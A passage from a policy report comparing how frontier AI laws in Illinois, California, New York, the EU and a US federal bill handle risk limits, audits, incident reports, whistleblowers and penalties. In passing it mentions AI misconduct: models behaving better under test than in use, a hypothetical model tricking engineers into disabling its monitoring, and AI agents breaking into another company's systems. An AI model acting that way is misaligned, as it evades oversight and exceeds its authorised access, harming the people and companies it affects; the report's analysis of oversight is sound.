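Such a figure would be easy to borrow, but showing that a model met it would be extremely hard. Aviation regulators had millions of flight hours to work from, while AI developers have no comparable record of disasters. Developers also replace their models so often that a good record with one is only weak evidence about the next. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves, but a model may behave better during tests than in use. Above all, much of the risk from AI comes from people who look for the weakest safeguard and attack it, so failures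 don't occur at a steady, random rate.

A numerical limit could also encourage false precision. A developer that had to show a risk below 1 in 5,000 could probably find assumptions that produced 1 in 6,000. The difficulty is more basic for harm to rights, because people disagree about what to count. Teichmann points out that the AI Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or intrusion into privacy, and leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out what is acceptable.

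A developer that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster, whether or not it writes the figure down. "Unlikely" might mean 1 in 20 to one executive and 1 in 10,000 to another, and they could approve the same release without noticing that they disagree. Stating a rough range, such as between 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000 a year, would reveal the disagreement and the assumptions behind it. Nuclear engineers' risk estimates are also uncertain, but they still help identify which part of a plant contributes most to the danger.

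This reply seems right about estimates, but it is less convincing as a case for fining a company that exceeds a limit. A court could not yet tell an honest estimate of 1 in 6,000 from a convenient one, particularly if nobody outside the company had checked it. A reasonable first step would be to require every large developer to publish its estimated range, the highest risk it would accept, and its reasons for both. The Code already permits numerical estimates, so the change for its signatories would be that they could no longer use only words.

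Developers are best placed to estimate the risk, but that doesn't give them special authority to choose the limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the acceptability of risk as a value judgement, which needs input from regulators and the people affected if the public is to regard it as legitimate. A developer gets most of the profit from releasing a model early, while most of the people an engineered epidemic would kill have no connection with the company. Legislators routinely make this kind of choice about dams, drugs and chemical plants. They could set a provisional limit for AI and revise it as the estimates improve.

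## How much outside checking do the laws require, and why did some drop the audit?

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can check whether developers stay within it. Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of large developers every year, starting in 2028. Legislators in California and New York also wrote audit clauses but later removed them. A bill in Congress goes further than any of these laws, but the House has not voted on it.

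### From the developer's word to constant inspection

With no outside check, the public has only the developer's word that its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). If a developer claims, for example, that its filters stop 97 of every 100 dangerous requests, the level determines how much the auditor sees when checking that claim and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

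An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor can send requests to several versions of the model and switch the filters on and off, which is enough to measure how well the filters work on the copies provided. The auditor also reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff, but largely accepts what the company says. This would expose filters that plainly fail, but probably not an ability that only a skilled tester can bring out or a written procedure that staff ignore.

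At AAL-2 the auditor also sees samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the paperwork behind its decisions. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers are using. If the company had tested its filters five times and reported only the best result, the auditor could find out. But the auditor could miss an unfiltered copy that the company ran for its own staff and kept out of the records.

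An AAL-3 auditor would probably find that copy, because they may examine any model, system or decision and they watch major decisions as the company makes them. A company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to catch such tampering with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

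| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company states | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
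| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's predictions of when the higher levels will be ready.

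Internal audit falls outside this scale because it serves the company's board, not the public. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks normally have one. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information, so they could see more than an outsider at AAL-2, and do so all year round. But the board decides what to do about their findings and doesn't have to tell anyone else.

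Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because users find new tricks and developers change the design. They expect findings about who has the authority to stop a release to last much longer. They estimate that major models are released about 110 days apart, so an annual auditor would have about three new models to review at each visit. An internal team could monitor models between visits. The EU's Code of Practice, which also provides for external evaluators, requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, and an internal audit team could do this.

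### The clauses that disappeared

California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, although auditing was not among his main objections.

The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto revived the idea in June 2025, when its final report recommended third-party assessments. The following month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give what the committee's staff called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

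Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill that September. The July draft would also have made developers disclose how much access any outside assessor had before release, whether the assessor was independent, and any limits the developer had put on what the assessor could say. Illinois later required much less, only that reports on new models summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

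New York's legislature dropped the RAISE Act's annual audit when it amended the act in 2026. The most likely explanation is that legislators replaced much of the act's text with that of California's law, which by then had no audit clause.

New York's law appears to require no audit, although some press reports have said that a single one remained. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, which would be wrong if New York had required even one three months earlier. Latham & Watkins also find nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in California's or New York's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's amended RAISE Act with laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks.

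### What an Illinois auditor will check

Under Illinois's SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's text, in the version the Senate passed, sets out how the audit must be done. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the final bill, confirms that the bill kept the annual audit and the rules on access, reporting and publication.

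The auditor needs demonstrated competence but not a licence. That competence must include experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that had hired such people could qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has some reason to be lenient.

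Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are much better defined in accounting than they yet are in AI safety. They get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The text does not mention staff or working models, so an auditor who wanted an interview or a test account would have to argue that these count as "materials".

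The audit checks compliance, so if a developer promises in its framework that its filters will stop 80 per cent of dangerous requests and they stop 82 per cent, it passes, even if most experts would want 99. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but the auditor only has to establish that the developer carried out the review. The auditor does have to judge the quality of the developer's internal controls, in a detailed assessment that includes whether the senior people responsible for them have real power.

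The audit covers only one section of the act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and honest statements. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain the redactions as far as it can. Officials also receive the redacted copy, and the text gives them no clear right to see the unredacted report.

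Even so, this kind of audit could have done a lot to settle whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though not whether the release was wise.

### The federal bill's two checks

The FRONTIER Act would cover both compliance and adequacy, with a separate check for each. It grew out of a discussion draft of June 2026 called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft gave both jobs to licensed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would have verified compliance with the law and also judged adequacy. The bill that followed in July splits the work:

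| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Who checks | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | The same | An IVO with a federal licence |
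| Question | Did the developer comply with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The same | The same, but officials can challenge the redactions |

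The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives sets the goal and lets competing organisations choose the methods. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it intends to use. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

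That goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law in force has such a test. Such a test would, at least formally, take the final decision on residual risk away from the developer.

The test is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model brings $40 billion in benefits each year and has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A further safeguard costing $50 million a year might halve the risk and prevent an average of $5 billion in annual losses, but the test would not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Leaving out such a cheap safeguard would be indefensible under the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

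After each assessment, the IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report it within a week. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill sets no fine for simply rejecting a recommendation, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

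An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for creating verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". That is only partly true, because the bill would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

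On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the federal assessment would be roughly AAL-2, with a few AAL-3 features, such as continuing access and unredacted reports to an oversight body. But at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and under the bill, the developer hires its own IVO. The Illinois audit is harder to place. Its access to internal documents could match AAL-2, but an auditor could apparently complete it without any model testing, which AAL-1 requires.

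### Where the bill stands

None of this is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September 2026 the bill's main sponsor, Representative Obernolte, hoped for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined AI package in December.

The bill's sponsors are rewriting it. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November, co-sponsor Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not appeared ten days later.

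A new Congress takes over in January, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One of their incoming House leaders, Ted Lieu, is already drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). Federal audits therefore have influential supporters, but the text of the law isn't settled. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

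### Is a mandate worth having yet?

The shortage of auditors is the reason best documented in the legislative record, but it justifies delaying audits better than dropping them. California's draft already allowed more than four years before audits began. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem by starting the duty to hire an IVO only a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. Demand would also be small at one audit per company a year. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

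Such a small market also makes auditors dependent on each customer. If there are ten, an auditor that offends one loses a tenth of its possible business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have varied sources of income, and propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Illinois's only protection against this problem is its rules on financial interests and payment. Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory and are stuck on the same problem, according to Keith.

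Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, objected at the December panel that legislators must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. TechNet, another trade group, has objected to audits based on subjective private judgements.

Both objections are much stronger against adequacy reviews than against compliance audits. A compliance auditor can use the developer's own framework as the standard, and finding that the framework is too vague to apply would also be useful. Judging adequacy is more subjective, and two competent reviewers could disagree about the same safeguards. But under current state law, the company that profits from the release makes that subjective judgement itself, in private. An outside reviewer whose reasons a regulator can read is surely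 an improvement.

Standards could also take a very long time to settle. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensed organisations should judge adequacy because detailed technical rules in a statute could not change as models do. This is a good argument against fixing the tests in law, but two IVOs with different methods could reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and developers would soon learn which was easier to satisfy. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would have to prevent that.

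Cost is a weaker reason for dropping the audit. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Staff time and possible delays to a release could matter more than the fee. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data. But at the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers as well as safety advocates supported third-party auditing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling for laws that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the laboratories.

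Trade secrets are a real concern, because an auditor who can inspect a model's internals could leak them. Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper technical access improves assurance but also increases security risk. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. Secrecy justifies reading rooms and redactions, which both Illinois and the federal bill allow, but it doesn't justify letting the developer alone decide what the regulator may see, as Illinois comes close to doing.

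Governments could encourage audits without requiring them. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts and requiring companies that sell to the government to carry insurance for AI risks, since insurers would want evidence before setting a price. These measures could help the audit market grow, but they would have the least effect on developers willing to forgo government customers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), supports the direction of the federal bill but not its terms.

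The case for compulsory compliance audits is already good, because they need few auditors and no new theory of safety. California could have kept its 2030 date and postponed it if the auditors were not ready. Compulsory adequacy reviews are riskier, and the FRONTIER Act's plan to begin with a few very large developers is a sensible way to limit that risk.

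## How do American states limit the risk without a full audit?

California and New York rely on developers' own disclosures. Under both states' laws, a large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, summarise its risk assessments, report certain incidents and tell the truth about all of this. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue.

The two laws share most of their wording. The table lists the main differences, based on AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act.

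| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
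| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | For some employees | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes |

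### How a safety plan becomes enforceable

The major developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it. If a company broke its framework, the main consequence was embarrassment. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that breaks its framework now breaks the law.

If a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release and the company releases a model after three days, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model is dangerous or has hurt anybody. This reduces one part of the residual risk, the chance that a safeguard exists only on paper, but it doesn't help when the company never promised the safeguard.

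The ten subjects that developers must address under SB 53 include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of the model's weights (the internal numbers a thief would need to copy it). But staff at the California State Assembly noted that the law sets no specific standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessment by stating that it seldom uses outside assessors.

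New York requires frameworks to be written "in detail", and California's law doesn't include those words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, despite this difference. Both states can penalise a company for failing to publish a "compliant document". Because of the words "in detail", New York's attorney general could argue that a framework too vague to follow is itself a violation, an argument that would be weaker in California.

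A developer can also change its promise, and it has 30 days to publish a material change. The company in the example could therefore cut its testing period to three days on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the new framework at the end of the month. The wording seems to allow this, although leaving the old version online until then might count as a misleading statement.

The developer also decides, at least at first, what the public sees. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it redacts the length of the testing period, outsiders can't tell whether it tested for as long as it promised. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the redacted text for five years, so a later investigation could recover it. Neither law requires the developer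 to send the state an unredacted copy.

Flexibility is a good reason to let companies write the plan, but not to leave their accounts of their own tests unchecked. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call SB 53 a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment.

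### Reports at release

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their framework.

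These reports are meant to stop a developer from releasing a model with a danger that only the developer knows about. But the developer can publish the report at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before the release. If people can download the model, nobody can recall the copies when critics find a gap in the testing the next day. The report also contains only summaries, so a developer that ran a test five times could describe it in one sentence, as long as the sentence wasn't misleading.

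### Summaries of risk from internal use

Transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. Laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model.

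Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries address a danger that the public cannot see, but they can arrive late. New York's current guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a company's staff start using a new model on 4 January, the summary is not due until 30 April, nearly four months later, when they may already be using the model's successor.

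The duty also depends on the developer having made an assessment. The framework must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use, but if the developer commits to only one assessment a year, the state may get nothing new in the other three quarters.

Both states keep the summaries confidential, so no watchdog group can compare them with the published framework. Officials have to notice any problem themselves, and neither law gives them a specific power to stop a company from using a worrying model internally. New York's officials may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Narayan proposes sharing them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would help if another state had experts that New York lacked.

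### The ban on misleading statements

These documents are more useful if lying in them is illegal. Both laws forbid any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban applies beyond the required reports, so it could cover a chief executive's remarks in an interview.

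The law exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. The exemption is sensible because safety tests are uncertain, and without it companies would have reason to publish as little as possible. But it also protects the claims that are hardest to check. If a company concludes from indirect tests that its model cannot work alone for long periods, and its own experts agree, the state would struggle to prove the conclusion unreasonable, even if it later turned out to be wrong.

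### Incident reports

An incident report can help officials contain the damage from an accident and warn other developers, but it cannot prevent the first accident. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use.

Suppose that on 1 March a developer's software raises an alarm about a model. By 3 March, engineers have strong evidence that the model tricked them into switching off its monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. They finish investigating on 20 March. New York's reporting deadline is 6 March, because its 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency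 In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers. California's deadline could be 18 March if discovery means having strong evidence, or 4 April if it means finishing the investigation.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, it must also send the 72-hour report, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

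Besides being shorter, New York's deadline is better because a company cannot postpone the report by leaving its investigation unfinished. However, early reports are likely to contain mistakes, and both laws allow but do not require a developer to correct or add to a report later. An official could therefore receive a hurried report and never learn what the investigation found.

The largest weakness is the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes many thefts and break-ins by AI agents. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, but officials are only required to review reports from developers. The public will learn little from either kind of report, because both are exempt from public records laws and each state will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first summary is due from January 2027 in California and from January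 2028 in New York.

### Whistleblowers

The closest substitute for an auditor with inside access under these laws is an employee who knows that the published plan is false. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

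The protection is strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues over being fired, for example, has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. Covered employees can also report dangers from the company's smaller models, which the rules on frameworks and incident reports don't cover.

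SB 53's whistleblower protections for covered employees apply only to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. For example, an engineer whose job is to make a model faster isn't a covered employee, even if they notice that someone has switched off a safety filter. If the developer promised the filter in its framework, California's general whistleblower law should still protect the engineer, because SB 53 preserves other employees' right to report violations. If the framework never mentioned a filter, switching it off is dangerous but perhaps not a violation, and the engineer may have no protection.

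"Illusion" is therefore too strong, but employees outside the safety team have the least protection when the company's plan is weakest. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who gives documents to a watchdog group or a journalist cannot rely on it.

In November 2026 an expert panel advising Governor Newsom recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Covering the whole technical staff would be at least as useful. New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own, though it leaves rights under other laws intact.

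### What a violation costs

Penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. They are meant to give developers a reason to meet their other duties, but the sums are small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Suppose skipping a promised two-week test would gain a company $30 million in sales, and there is a 1 in 10 chance of the state finding out and winning the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would keep $29 million. The state might be able to count several violations in one release, but neither act specifies how to count them. Bad publicity and the loss of cautious customers probably deter companies more than the fine does.

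Earlier bills had higher penalties. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 set penalties as a share of computing costs, up to 10 per cent for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That would have been up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. With that penalty, the company in the example would still gain on average by skipping the test if it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, but would lose if the chance were above 30 per cent.

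Smaller frontier developers face no such fines, but they too must report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Under both laws, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### New York's new office

New York has created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office doesn't judge whether any model is safe. Failing to file costs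 $1,000 a day.

DIGIT's power to make rules is more important. It takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January. Until then, the office can prepare rules and issue guidance, such as the quarterly deadlines. After that, it can adopt regulations and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The act's examples include reporting what happened after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

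DIGIT could use this power to fix several of the weaknesses above. It could require developers to send a final report after they finish investigating an incident. It could probably ask for near misses too, since the act's examples aren't a complete list. It might be able to demand unredacted frameworks, because the right to redact applies to documents a developer "publishes", and a confidential filing isn't published. Developers would surely contest that reading.

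Everything the section mentions concerns information, so a rule made under this power would be open to challenge if it ordered an independent audit or set a maximum level of risk. A rule requiring developers to state which of their safety claims an outsider had checked would be much easier to defend. California has no equivalent power, so its legislature would have to pass a new law to make the same changes.

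DIGIT will also need people who can understand what it receives. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and large developers will share the running costs. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office's first full-time hire, announced in September, was Marc Gilman, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, and that more staff will follow. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the frameworks and independently evaluate advanced AI systems. But the act gives the centre no right to access a company's models, so its evaluations may depend on the company's cooperation.

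### The first complaint

SB 53 lets outsiders use a developer's public documents to allege that it broke the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project did this in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, based on a comparison of OpenAI's framework with its safety report for the model. Before SB 53, the same comparison would have shown only that OpenAI had broken a promise.

The documents could not settle the matter, partly because OpenAI had put its narrower reading of the framework in the safety report. If this reading materially changed the framework, rather than just explaining what it already meant, OpenAI had to publish a modified version and a justification within 30 days. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rules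 before the release.

The attorney general has apparently announced no outcome since. Perhaps officials examined the complaint and found OpenAI's reading reasonable, or perhaps they never looked. The next company with an ambiguous framework has learned nothing about what the law requires. (The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, over its agents' cyberattacks.)

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty. It warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that in August, a month after its agents' break-in, the company said it wanted the law to go further. Fortune also quotes an expert's view that tougher rules could also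 hold back OpenAI's competitors.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on making this approach work. Its title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's working group.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues say legislators face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. They think the need for this evidence has grown since the law passed, because models have now exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

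They argue that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risk for years. Their three examples are which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. A detailed framework gives the attorney general something to enforce, but it may also help attackers, and a company that fears penalties may promise less. Sorting matters because a report of a model deceiving its developer may look minor next to a report of an injury, yet be the better warning of a catastrophe.

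They regard SB 53 as a first step and recommend that California also strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also want the federal government to learn from the state's experience. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the result. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

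Their description of SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim is generous, because the text mostly empowers those bodies to receive documents. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model, interview staff or read an unredacted framework. The attorney general can investigate, but needs a reason to start. These limits also weaken the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence. If five developers each file four summaries a year, officials will have 20 documents and no routine way to tell which are accurate.

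California may soon add some of the missing verification. Newsom's executive order of September 2026 asked experts to consider independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In November the panel recommended independent testing and wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also wanted developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of this is law, but the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

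Legislators who can pass only part of the package should widen the definition of an incident before they shorten the reporting deadline. Cutting the deadline to 48 hours has no effect on break-ins that developers don't have to report.

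## How does the EU limit the risk without a full audit?

In the EU, as in California, developers assess the risk of their own models, and no law requires them to hire an auditor. But the European Commission's AI Office gets fuller documents than any American state does. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand evidence, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it and impose heavy fines. The AI Office has few staff for this work, so how much these powers limit the risk depends largely on whether developers expect it to use them.

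### What developers send to the AI Office

Most of the routine checks come from the Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, the signatory must itself assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, which are the same two questions an auditor would ask.

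The model report is due by the time of release. It contains the developer's justification for going ahead and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. It must also give all the test results relevant to understanding the risk, so a developer that ran a test five times shouldn't report only the best run. For each relevant test, it includes at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the AI Office can ask for many more. The samples can show, for instance, that a model failed a task only because the testing software crashed.

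California gets nothing comparable. Still, the developer chooses the tests and selects the samples. The AI Office doesn't approve releases and may not get the report until release day. The developer must normally send an updated report on its most capable models every six months.

### External evaluators and the exemptions

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test each model for systemic risk before release. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and outside its control. They should get enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, they might learn only that the model refuses dangerous requests, not what it could do if somebody removed the refusals.

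After release, the developer must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again including its least protected version. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. No American state law has an equivalent. But these evaluators test only the model, so they may never learn whether the company's staff ignored the framework.

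Several exemptions reduce verification intensity, meaning how often, how deeply and how independently somebody checks a developer's claims.

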